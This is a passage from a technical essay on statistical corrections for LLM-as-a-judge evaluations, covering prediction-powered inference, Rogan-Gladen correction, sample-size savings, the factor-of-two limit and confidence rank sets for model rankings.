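| 68% | 0.37 | 0.0286 | 0.35 | 0.0233 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.0255 | 0.48 | 0.0218 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.0166 | 0.77 | 0.0155 |

The 68% row matches the agreement rate of one LLM judge in the first section. Using such a judge at full weight would increase the standard error by 14%, while using it at the optimal weight would reduce the standard error by 7%.

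Agreement is a poor guide to r when people are not evenly split. If people prefer B 90% of the time and the judge always picks B, they agree on 90% of cases, but the correlation is zero because the judge's choice never varies. A judge that always preferred the answer people reject would be as useful as a perfect one, because its optimal weight would be negative.

Adding judge comparisons soon stops helping. In the example, an unlimited number would reduce the standard error only from 0.0218 to 0.0217, because the remaining error comes from the 400 human votes.

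In practice the analyst has to estimate λ* from the same labelled cases, so the corrected estimate is no longer exactly unbiased. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that its intervals still have the right coverage in large samples, and that its large-sample variance is never higher than that of the human-only or the full-weight estimate. The coverage guarantee would be asymptotic even with a fixed weight.

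Estimating the weight from few labels adds variance. For normally distributed data and an unlimited judge sample, standard regression theory implies that using the judge with an estimated weight gives lower variance than the human labels alone only if r² is above 1/(n − 2). This requires a correlation above 0.05 with 400 labels and above 0.19 with 30, so the added variance matters mainly for weak judges and very small samples.

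Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They drew outcomes with a variance of 1 and added noise to them to create predictions. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the tuned estimate performed like the full-weight estimate, and at 2 it performed much like the human-only baseline. At 1 it was clearly better than both, which follows from the formulas because full weight then has about the same variance as the human-only estimate, while a weight near one half cuts that variance almost in half.

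To rank several systems, an analyst needs estimates of all their win rates and of how the errors in those estimates are correlated. Chatzi and colleagues apply the same weighted correction to all the win rates at once and build their rank sets from the result.

### Correction through the judge's error rates

Epidemiologists have long had a similar problem when they estimate what share of a population is sick from a screening test that misclassifies some sick people and some healthy ones. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 that uses the test's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for LLM judges.

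Let q₁ be the probability that the judge prefers B when a person does (its sensitivity), and q₀ the probability that it prefers the opponent when a person does (its specificity). In this notation, the earlier formula for two-level verdicts gives the judge's win rate for B as

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for the human win rate gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. In the example, q₁ = 171/204 = 0.838 and q₀ = 127/196 = 0.648, so J = 0.486 and the estimate is (0.61 + 0.648 − 1)/0.486 = 0.531.

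When the error rates come from the same random sample of labelled cases, some algebra turns the Rogan-Gladen estimate into the PPI formula with a weight of 1/J:

θ̂ = 0.51 + (0.61 − 0.60)/0.486 = 0.531

So Rogan-Gladen gives the judge a weight of 2.06, although the best weight is about 0.48. The resulting estimate has a standard error of about 0.045, nearly twice that of the human votes alone.

With two possible verdicts, the optimal weight is the probability that a person prefers B when the judge does, minus the probability that a person prefers B when the judge prefers the opponent, all divided by 1 + n/N. This weight is at most 1, and Rogan-Gladen's weight, 1/J, is at least 1 for any judge that does better than chance. Full-weight PPI uses a weight of 1, which lies between them. Since the variance grows as the weight moves away from its optimum, full-weight PPI is at least as precise as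 Rogan-Gladen, and PPI with the optimal weight is at least as precise as either.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves this ordering for large samples and shows that full-weight PPI and Rogan-Gladen are equally precise only if the judge is perfect. It also proves that, with two possible verdicts, optimally weighted PPI has the smallest large-sample variance of any standard estimator that makes no further assumptions.

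Rogan-Gladen beats the human-only baseline only when the judge agrees with people on more than 86% of comparisons, while the threshold for full-weight PPI is 76%. Both figures assume that people are evenly split, that the judge errs equally in both directions, and that there are 25 judge-only cases per human label.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Arena votes for three pairs of models, each including Claude Opus 4. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes. They treated a random 10% as labelled, used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The nominal coverage was 90%.

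| Method | Coverage | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on pair and judge | Not comparable, since coverage fails |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI, full weight | Slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI, tuned weight | Close to 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

An interval 0.76 wide barely narrows down a win rate, which can only lie between 0 and 1. The judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by such small numbers inflates every sampling error.

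The experiment is good evidence that PPI works better than Rogan-Gladen, but not that it works better than human data alone, because Chen and colleagues don't include a human-only baseline. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, which is no wider than the tuned PPI intervals. The judges were also too weak to have contributed much.

### What each correction assumes

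If the labelled sample is random, neither correction requires the judge's errors to follow a particular pattern. Rogan-Gladen only requires that J is not zero, but it is biased in small samples because it is a ratio of estimates. For a judge that is right with probability q whichever answer people prefer, Lee and colleagues show that this bias is smaller than that of the raw judge average once the number of labels is large compared with 2q/(2q − 1)². This formula gives 6 for a judge that is right 75% of the time, 30 at 60% and 110 at 55%.

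The assumptions differ when the labels come from a different source than the data being evaluated. Rogan-Gladen then requires the judge's two error rates to be the same in both sources, which is the constancy condition that Vossler and colleagues used. Full-weight PPI requires the average difference between the judge's labels and people's labels to be the same in both.

Suppose we use the labels for B to correct the judge's win rate for a new system, D, whose human win rate is 0.40. If the judge has the same error rates on D as on B, it gives D a win rate of 0.547. Rogan-Gladen correctly returns 0.40, while subtracting B's gap of 0.09 gives 0.457. If the gap is the same instead, the judge gives D a win rate of 0.49. Subtracting the gap then gives the correct 0.40, while Rogan-Gladen gives 0.284.

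Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it stays valid when the share of good answers changes but the judge's error rates don't. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a clear case in which the error rates do change. He had two judges mark the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. On biology, J for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison, as it did in the biology test, where the estimated difference was confidently negative but the true difference was positive.

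Fiedler simulated two systems whose true accuracies differed by 0.05, with J at 0.3 for one of them. When J was 0.6 for the other, Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected judge. Tuned PPI stayed close to its nominal coverage because it used separate labels for each system.

Sharing a PPI correction between systems would also fail. In the running example, subtracting B's gap from the judge's win rates for both A and B would leave B ahead, although people prefer A. A valid correction needs human comparisons that involve every system in the ranking, which removes much of the reduction in human labeling that makes shared error rates attractive. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its uncertainty for each system before relying on shared rates, but this check also requires human labels for each system.

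### Verdicts with more than two values

PPI needs only one number per case from people and one from the judge. If a tie counts as half a win, Y can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the formulas stay the same. The judge can also report a probability instead of a vote, which often raises the correlation because it separates confident verdicts from nearly even ones.

A single weight may then waste information. Suppose people's preferences barely change as the judge's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but change sharply above 0.8. Multiplying every probability by the same λ can't represent that relationship. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the average human outcome at each level of the judge's output and use that as the prediction. In their simulations with three judge categories, all the corrected methods kept their coverage, and this one gave the narrowest intervals when the relationship was far from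 a straight line.

Search engines add a complication because they return lists. Developers often measure them by *Precision@K*, the share of the top K results that are relevant, averaged over queries. People label individual results, but this share is calculated once per query. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapted PPI to this case for an Amazon shopping application.

For each query, the judge gives a probability that each of the top K results is relevant. PRECISE treats the results as independent, calculates the probability of every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results, and averages Precision@K over those patterns to get one judge value per query. For a small set of queries, human labels for the top K results give the corresponding human value. The weighted PPI formula then combines the human and judge values.

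Only the top K results affect the metric, so only 2ᴷ relevance patterns matter (16 when K is 4), rather than the unmanageable number possible across a catalogue of millions of products.

Expected Precision@K is the average of the judge's probabilities for the K results, whether or not the results are independent. If the probabilities for four results are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected precision is 0.65. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) lists the independence assumption as a limitation. The assumption would matter for other metrics, such as the chance that at least one result is relevant. Even for those metrics, a false assumption would make the judge's values less informative but would not bias the corrected estimate.

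Divekar and Majumder tested the method on ESCI, a public set of difficult shopping queries with human relevance labels. They repeatedly drew 30 queries, each with labels for its top four results, and added judgments on 60,000 other queries.

| Estimate of Precision@4 | Standard error (percentage points) | Cost of judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 4.45 | – |
| With Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | $946 |
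| With Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | $79 |
| With Jina Turbo, a small relevance model | 4.26 | under $5 |

The fall from 4.45 to 3.50 is 21%. If the weight was optimal, the variance formula implies a correlation of about 0.62 between Sonnet's values and people's.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The results come from 50 samples of labelled queries, so each standard error is uncertain by roughly 10%. Another table in the same paper gives Sonnet a standard error of 4.45 with 60,000 extra queries, no better than human labels alone, and 3.45 with only 300. With a well-chosen weight, more judge data shouldn't make the estimate worse, so random variation or a difference in set-up probably explains the conflict.

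The paper also reports a bias of 1.04 points for human labels alone and 0.29 with Haiku. An average of randomly sampled human labels is unbiased, so the 1.04 must be due to chance, and the lower figure with Haiku is not evidence of a better method.

PRECISE also departs from the conditions of the proof because Divekar and Majumder adjust the judge's probabilities to fit the labelled queries and then measure its remaining bias on the same queries. The adjusted judge will tend to look more accurate on those queries than elsewhere, so the correction may be too small. With 30 queries this could matter. A safer procedure would fit the adjustment on half the labels, measure the bias on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates.

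The method's use in production is weaker evidence than it first appears. The team compared two new ways of rewriting customers' search queries, T1 and T2, with the existing system, using 100 labelled queries and 8,400 judged ones. In a later A/B test, which randomly assigned customers to the three versions, T1 raised daily sales by 4.07% and T2 by 1.74%. Divekar and Majumder report that PRECISE had correctly predicted this order.

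It did so for Precision@4 under a strict definition of relevance, where T1 led T2 by 0.9 points. But the team made six such comparisons, using two definitions of relevance and three values of K. The corrected estimates favoured T1 in three and T2 in three, while the 100 human-labelled queries alone favoured T1 in all six. The judge slightly preferred T2, and its preference counted almost in full because the team had given the judge a weight of 0.95.

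## How many human comparisons the guarantee costs

PPI keeps the guarantee and reduces the variance, so an evaluator needs fewer human comparisons for the same power. How many fewer depends mainly on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's votes.

Consider again two systems, A and B, that people split 52 to 48. An evaluator who tests for a difference at the 5% level (two-sided) and wants an 80% chance of certifying A needs

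n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

human comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. σ² is the variance of a single vote, about 0.25 here, and Δ is the distance from an even split, 0.02. The result is 4,900. Halving the margin quadruples the cost, so a 51–49 split would take 19,600 comparisons, while a 54–46 split would take only about 1,200.

The number of human comparisons needed is proportional to the variance. From this, Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive a rule of thumb that plentiful judge data reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and errs equally in both directions, r is about 0.6 for this pair. The evaluator then needs 4,900 × (1 − 0.36), or about 3,140, human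 comparisons.

Under the weak-oracle assumption, the same judge requires no human comparisons. Its random flips reduce A's share from 52% to 51.2%, so the margin falls from 0.02 to 0.012. Detecting that margin takes 4,900 × (0.02/0.012)² ≈ 13,600 comparisons by the judge.

| Correlation | Agreement with people | Human comparisons, no assumption about the judge | Power of those comparisons without the judge | Judge comparisons under the weak-oracle assumption (no human ones) |
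|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 4,460 | 76% | 54,400 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 3,140 | 61% | 13,600 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1,760 | 39% | 7,700 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 930 | 23% | 6,000 |

The third column shows how many human votes are needed without the assumption. With the 80% judge, people need to cast 3,140 votes instead of none. Even with a judge that agrees with 95% of votes, they still need to cast 930.

Instead of collecting fewer human votes, an evaluator can keep all 4,900 and detect a smaller difference. With r = 0.6, the smallest split that the test detects with 80% power falls from 52–48 to 51.6–48.4.

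### Limited judge data, prices and pilots

These figures assume unlimited judge data. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for a finite pool. If people alone would need n₀ labels and the judge rates T cases, including the ones that people label, then

n = (1 − r²) / (1/n₀ − r²/T)

For the 52–48 pair and r = 0.6, this gives about 3,810 human comparisons when the judge rates 10,000 cases, 3,440 at 20,000 and 3,250 at 50,000. Enlarging the pool saves fewer human labels when the judge is weak. In Kim's example, which would need 100 human labels without a judge, doubling the pool from 200 to 400 cases lowers the requirement from 33 to 25 if r² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if r² is 0.1.

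Judge comparisons also cost money. For reviewing service transcripts, Ao and colleagues give prices of one cent per judge comparison and 20 cents per human comparison. At these prices, the cheapest design for r = 0.6 combines about 3,660 human comparisons with 12,300 judged cases. It costs about $855, compared with $980 for people alone, a saving of 13% rather than the 36% possible in the limit. A judge with a correlation below about 0.43 costs more than it saves, however the evaluator divides the budget. When physicians make the human comparisons, the judge's fee hardly matters and the saving approaches 36%.

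The evaluator has to estimate r before the study, usually from a pilot, and estimates from small pilots are rough. If the judge agrees with people on 80 of 100 pilot comparisons, the exact 95% interval for its agreement rate runs from 71% to 87%. The 52–48 pair could then need from about 2,200 to 4,100 human comparisons, so planning for the higher figure is safer.

Some evaluators have people and the judge rate each answer separately, then compare two systems' ratings on the same prompts. Chen, Guo and Li show that the saving then depends on the correlation between the human difference in ratings and the judge's difference, so the pilot must measure that correlation. Suppose three quarters of the variance in each system's ratings comes from the difficulty of the prompt, and the judge matches people perfectly on difficulty but not at all on the rest. For each system separately, the correlation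 is 0.75, which suggests a saving of 56%. But difficulty cancels out when we subtract one system's rating from the other's, so the correlation between the differences is zero and the judge does not reduce the number of human ratings needed.

### More data under a false assumption

The weak-oracle column of the table is attractive because judge comparisons are so cheap. It is also very sensitive to the assumption behind it. Suppose the judge errs on 22% of the cases where people prefer A and on 18% of the cases where they prefer B. It still agrees with people about 80% of the time, but it now prefers A in

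0.52 × 0.78 + 0.48 × 0.18 = 49.2%

of comparisons. The table shows what a test on the judge's votes alone would conclude.

| Judge comparisons | Errors of 20% and 20%: chance of certifying A (correct) | Errors of 22% and 18%: chance of certifying B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 36% |
| 50,000 | over 99% | 95% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

More data increases certainty in both columns, but the answer is right in only one of them, and the evaluator can't tell from the judge's votes which column applies.

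PPI needs about 3,140 human comparisons for 80% power in both cases, because the correlation is close to 0.6 for either judge. The chance of certifying B is close to zero. The human votes protect against a four-point difference in error rates that a pilot of a few hundred comparisons would probably miss.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a system's score by maximum likelihood, with constraints on the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Correct constraints add information, but they would have to be very tight to settle a close contest on their own. For example, if the judge prefers A 51.2% of the time, its votes establish that people prefer A only if the evaluator knows that the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates differ by less than 2.4 percentage points.

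Even when a judge has a high agreement score, tests on its scores can produce many false positives. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges scoring conditions that did not truly differ, so a valid test would report a difference only 5% of the time. He measured agreement partly by Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With yes-or-no scores, tests on the raw judge data could still give about 37% false positives at κ = 0.81, a level researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". With rating scales, the false positive rate was highest at agreement scores of 0.80 to 0.90 on several common measures, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. The PPI versions of the same tests stayed near 5% throughout.

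The risk peaks at high agreement, probably because high agreement means little noise, and a constant bias is easier to detect when there is less noise. Replacing a noisy judge with a consistent one then has much the same effect as collecting more data from the noisy one.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Even a perfect judge could not replace all the human comparisons when people disagree with one another. Suppose people split 80 to 20 on every prompt, favouring A on about half of the prompts and B on the rest. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would predict votes as well as anyone could from the prompt and the two answers, but a randomly chosen voter would still disagree with it 20% of the time. Its correlation with individual votes would be about 0.6, so it would save at most 36% of the human comparisons. If people were unanimous, a judge that made random errors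 on a fifth of cases would have the same limit.

Evaluators can estimate this ceiling without a judge by having two independently chosen people vote on each case in a sample. The correlation between their votes equals the highest r² that any judge can reach from the case alone. Let s be the share of people who prefer A on a given case. The best prediction of a vote is s, and the variance it explains is the variance of s between cases. The covariance of two people's votes on the same case is also the variance of s, because the votes have only s in common. In the example, s is 0.8 or 0.2 with a variance of 0.09, and a single vote has a variance of 0.25, so the ceiling is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36.

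When two systems are nearly tied overall, this correlation is twice the rate at which two people agree, minus one. In the example, two people agree on 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), which again gives 36%. If they agreed on 60% of cases, no judge could save more than 20% of the human votes, and if they agreed on 75%, the limit would be 50%. Collecting two votes on each of 300 cases would be enough to estimate this limit to within about 11 percentage points.

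Collecting more votes per case doesn't get around the ceiling. A good judge correlates more strongly with an average of five votes than with a single vote, because the average is less noisy, but each average requires five votes. After a perfect judge has accounted for the differences between prompts, the remaining variance is 0.16 divided by the total number of votes. The 52–48 pair therefore takes about 3,140 votes, whether from 3,140 cases with one vote each or 628 cases with five.

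The ceiling can be higher if the judge knows more or has to predict something else. A judge that also knew a voter's age or profession might predict that person's vote better than the general split allows, but its large sample would then need voter profiles representative of the target population. If the target were the majority's choice on each prompt, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 1. But that would no longer measure the win rate, and several people would have to vote on each prompt to establish its label.

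Arawjo recommends combining people with a judge only when people would reach "substantial agreement" with each other, conventionally a κ of at least 0.61. For a nearly level pair, κ between two randomly chosen people equals the largest share of human votes that a judge could save, so his rule excludes a judge whenever that share is below about 60%. That seems too strict when human votes are expensive. In the 80–20 example, κ is only 0.36, but saving up to 1,760 of 4,900 votes could still be worthwhile.

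### The factor-of-two limit

A second limit applies when the judge is no better than the system it evaluates, which is the usual situation for a newly released model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, consider outputs that are either successes or failures, such as correct and incorrect answers or wins and losses. Let b be the system's true success rate and a the judge's rate of agreement with the true verdicts. They prove that if

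0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then r² is at most one half. No unbiased correction can then make a human label worth more than two, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimators, to show that with binary verdicts no unbiased method has a lower variance than optimally weighted PPI. The remaining question is how large r² can be. To answer it, the proof writes r² as a function of b, a and the share of failures that the judge detects, then checks every point where a maximum could occur. r² approaches its upper limit of one half when the judge detects every failure, a equals b, and both rise towards 100%.

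Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 900 of the answers. The most useful judge with that accuracy flags all 100 wrong answers and mistakenly flags 100 correct ones. Every unflagged answer is then correct, but only half of the 200 flagged answers are wrong, and the flag doesn't show which. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without it. If the system and judge are equally accurate, this figure approaches 2 as their accuracy rises.

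A judge that misses failures is much less useful. If it approves every wrong answer, r² is at most 1/9, and a human label used with the judge is worth at most 1.125 labels used without it. This can happen in classification with two possible answers when the system is right wherever the judge is right, because the judge then makes every mistake the system makes and approves it. Such a judge also disagrees more often with better systems, and Dorner and colleagues prove that if every system in a group is right wherever the judge is right, the judge ranks the group in exactly the reverse order.

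Real judges don't always err at random. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B as a judge to supply the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and ranked the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The judge was 79% accurate, but its ranking differed greatly from the true one. A simulated judge that was only 60% accurate but chose its wrong answers at random preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

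They also used real verdicts to calculate 1/(1 − r²), the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed. On MMLU, with GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama 3 70B as judges, the factor was below two except when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot prompts, the factor was also below two for GPT-4's verdicts on six models, though it sometimes came close. The MT-Bench figures are probably too favourable for an evaluator interested in individual votes, because the analysis used the experts' majority verdict on each case as the target and left out ties.

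Other evidence suggests savings well below the limit. Dorner and colleagues report that in earlier studies of PPI with LLM judges, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. In the shopping-search test that Divekar reports, using the judge raised the effective sample size from 30 labelled queries to about 48, a gain of roughly 60%, though this estimate is uncertain.

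The theorem doesn't cover the 52–48 pair, because a judge's 80% agreement rate is higher than A's 52% success rate. The first table can therefore include a correlation of 0.9, at which one human vote combined with the judge's votes is as informative as more than five human votes alone. For such a pair, even a factor of two requires a judge that agrees with more than 85% of individual votes, which is possible only if two people agree with each other at least 75% of the time. The judge that agreed with 68.34% of human comparisons would reduce the number needed by about 13% if its errors are symmetric. In close preference contests, then, disagreement among people and ordinary judge error are usually what limit the savings. The factor-of-two theorem is more relevant to systems with high success rates, as on exams with answer keys or tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

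The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the system, with ε no greater than 1, a human label used with PPI is worth at most 2/ε labels used alone. A judge with half the system's error rate could therefore make one label worth four. The result also holds for judges that report probabilities, given a suitable definition of their error rate. In the MMLU experiments, using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities instead of its chosen answers always increased the saving. Each label was still worth less than two when the system was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4, and slightly more than two when it was Llama 3 70B.

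All of these models are now old. But the theorem's limit depends on how the judge compares with the system it judges, so progress in AI relaxes the limit only when the judge is ahead of the system. A developer choosing among small, cheap models has such a judge, but a developer testing its best model does not, unless the outputs are much easier to check than to produce.

Work published in 2026 doesn't overturn the limit. Chen, Guo and Li show that 1 − r² is the lowest factor that any asymptotically unbiased estimator of a human average can reach from a judge's output, where r is the correlation after the best recalibration of that output. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines several models and chooses which cases to label, and concludes that the models' predictive quality still limits efficiency. Zhou and colleagues make stronger assumptions, but they also find that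 human comparisons determine the leading term of the best achievable variance. An evaluator can do better than a factor of two by finding a judge with a higher correlation, or by adding assumptions and accepting the risk that they are false.

### When estimating the weight costs more than it saves

Estimating the judge's weight from few human labels makes PPI less precise, and *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exactly how much.

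The paper covers two versions of the method. The *single-sample* version uses all the labels both to choose the weight and to estimate the human average. The *cross-fitted* version divides the labels in half, chooses a weight on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. Cross-fitting keeps the estimate exactly unbiased, but each weight is chosen using only half of the labels.

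For normally distributed data and unlimited judge data, the cross-fitted estimate beats the human-only baseline only if the correlation between judge and human labels exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.28 with 30 labels, 0.14 with 100 and 0.07 with 400. The next table applies the variance formula to three judges.

| Human labels | Change in variance, r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
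|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +7% | −1% | −26% |
| 100 | +2% | −7% | −33% |
| 400 | +0.5% | −8% | −35% |
| No limit | 0% | −9% | −36% |

The loss from a useless judge is small and becomes negligible in a study with thousands of votes, but it matters more when an evaluator spreads a modest budget over many systems. With 400 comparisons among 12 systems, each system appears in about 67, which puts the threshold at about 0.18. Mani and colleagues also derive an exact formula for data that aren't normal. For any distribution, the cross-fitted method does worse than human labels alone if the expected squared error in estimating the covariance between judge and human verdicts exceeds the squared covariance.

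The single-sample version has a more serious problem with its confidence intervals. The usual variance formula treats the estimated weight as fixed in advance, so the interval is always at least as narrow as the human-only one, even when the estimate is less precise. Mani and colleagues tested this on a biological data set where predictions from AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures, had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the single-sample intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the cross-fitted or human-only intervals. The single-sample estimates tended to be more accurate than the cross-fitted ones, so the fault was mainly in the stated uncertainty, which matters more than accuracy to anyone who needs a guarantee.

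An evaluator who expects only a few dozen labels could instead fix the weight beforehand, perhaps using an earlier study with the same judge. A fixed weight adds no estimation error, and a cautious value such as 0.3 would help whenever the best weight is above 0.15.

Arawjo addresses this problem by shrinking the estimated weight when there are few labels. In his simulations with 1,000 judged cases, a human label was worth on average about 1.6 labels without the judge at r² = 0.4 and about 2.3 at r² = 0.6, while at r² = 0.2 the gain could be as little as 6%. He advises evaluators to aim for an r² of at least 0.4, discard the judge if r² falls below 0.2, and collect at least 30 human labels per system. For a nearly evenly matched pair and a judge with symmetric errors, an r² of 0.4 corresponds to agreement with about 82% of individual votes, and an r² of 0.2 to about 72%.

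## Building rank sets that cover the human ranking

The sample sizes so far were for a single difference, such as A's lead over B. A ranking of 12 systems involves 66 such differences. If all 12 systems were equally good, testing each difference separately at the 5% level would produce at least one false ordering more than half the time. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by building one confidence region for all the win rates together. They conclude that one system beats another only if that order holds everywhere in the region, then use these orderings to build a rank set for each system.

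### From corrected win rates to rank sets

The procedure first uses PPI to estimate every system's human win rate. Chatzi and colleagues use the same weight λ for all systems and choose it to minimise the sum of the estimates' variances. Each estimate averages over all the comparisons that include the system, so it matches the win rate only if the evaluator draws pairs evenly.

The next step is to work out how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are related. Let nᵢ be the number of human-labelled comparisons that include system i. For each of them, take the human result for i (1 for a win, 0 otherwise) and subtract λ times the judge's result for i. Let eᵢ be the difference between that number and its average over i's comparisons. Then

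Cov(θ̂ᵢ, θ̂ⱼ) ≈ (sum of eᵢeⱼ over labelled comparisons that include both i and j) / (nᵢnⱼ) + judge term

The judge term has the same form but uses the judge-only comparisons and λ times the judge's results. The counts nᵢ and nⱼ appear because each system's estimate is a sum divided by that system's count. When i and j are the same system, the first term is the variance of the corrected votes divided by nᵢ, as in the earlier formula for a single win rate.

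Suppose people vote 1,950 times on the running example, evenly across the three pairs, and there is no judge. Each system takes part in 1,300 comparisons and meets each rival 650 times. The variance of A's estimate is 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,300 = 0.000187, and B's is 0.000192. Whenever A beats B, A's estimate rises and B's falls, so their errors tend to have opposite signs. The product of the two residuals averages about −0.246 in the comparisons between A and B, which gives a covariance of −0.246 × 650 / 1,300² = −0.000095. The variance of the difference is then

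0.000187 + 0.000192 + 2 × 0.000095 = 0.000569

and its standard error is 0.024. Treating the two estimates as independent would give 0.0195, which is too small. The other two differences also have standard errors of about 0.024. With plentiful comparisons by a judge whose verdicts correlate with people's at 0.6, about 1,250 human votes would give the same precision.

The covariance formula that Chatzi and colleagues print divides by n², the square of the total number of labelled comparisons, for every pair of systems. This is correct only when there are two systems, because every comparison then includes both. With three systems compared equally often, the resulting standard errors are a third too small, and with 12 they are a sixth of the correct value. The mistake may be only in the text, not in the code. Ecosyste.ms' listing of the code, *Prediction-Powered Ranking* (2024), places the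 calculation in estimate.py, and anyone who uses the code should test that file first. With λ at zero, a system that wins a share p of its nᵢ comparisons should have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/nᵢ).

The confidence region is an ellipsoid centred on the estimates. It contains every set of win rates x for which

(x − θ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − θ̂) ≤ χ²

where Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix and χ² is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, one per system. For three systems and α = 0.05 it is 7.81.

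To compare A with B, the procedure looks at the plane on which the two have equal win rates. A is better on one side of the plane and B on the other. If the ellipsoid doesn't touch the plane, the same system is better at every point of the ellipsoid, and the procedure certifies that order. Within the ellipsoid, the difference between two win rates can depart from its estimate by at most √χ² standard errors, so the geometric test reduces to

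|θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ| > √χ² × SE(θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ)

This version also avoids inverting the covariance matrix. Inversion can be unstable when there are no ties, because the win rates then add up to about k/2 in every sample and the matrix is nearly singular.

Finally, the procedure sets each system's best possible rank to one plus the number of systems certified better than it, and its worst possible rank to k minus the number certified worse.

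Suppose the estimates in the running example equal the true win rates of 0.58 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.40 for C. The ellipsoid requires a gap of 2.80 × 0.024 = 0.067 to order two systems. A leads C by 0.18 and B leads C by 0.12, so both rank above C, but A's lead of 0.06 over B is too small to order them. A and B therefore both have the rank set 1–2, and C has only rank 3. The evaluator can't say which system is best, but can say that A and B are the top two. Sargent and colleagues use the same logic for their top-k claims, certifying a system as soon as its worst possible rank is k or better.

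With more systems, the rank sets overlap in less obvious ways. The next table uses five invented systems and assumes every pair needs a gap of 0.08.

| System | Estimated win rate | Certified better than it | Certified worse than it | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.62 | none | R, S, T | 1–2 |
| Q | 0.57 | none | S, T | 1–3 |
| R | 0.52 | P | S, T | 2–3 |
| S | 0.43 | P, Q, R | none | 4–5 |
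| T | 0.36 | P, Q, R | none | 4–5 |

The rank sets of P and R both include 2nd place, but the data are enough to certify that P is better than R. A reader who saw only the rank sets might wrongly conclude that the order of P and R was undecided. Evaluators should therefore publish the certified pairs along with the rank sets, since the guarantee covers both.

### Why the sets cover the true ranking

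Write l and u for the best and worst true rank of a system, which differ only if it ties with another. Two systems tied for first both have a true range of 1–2. With hats for the estimated ranks, the theorem of Chatzi and colleagues states that

lim P([l, u] lies within [l̂, û] for every system) ≥ 1 − α

as the number of human-labelled comparisons grows.

Suppose a system is truly 2nd but its rank set starts at 3rd. The procedure must then have certified two systems as better when only one is, so at least one certification is wrong. The procedure certifies a system as better only if it is better at every point of the ellipsoid, so the true win rates must lie outside the ellipsoid. The same argument applies if the worst rank in the set is better than the system's true rank. An error in any of the rank sets therefore requires the true win rates to lie outside the ellipsoid, and the probability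 of that approaches α.

All the errors depend on this one event, so an evaluator can draw any number of conclusions about ranks from the same ellipsoid without increasing the risk of error. This holds regardless of the judge's accuracy, which affects only the size of the ellipsoid and therefore how many orders the evaluator can certify.

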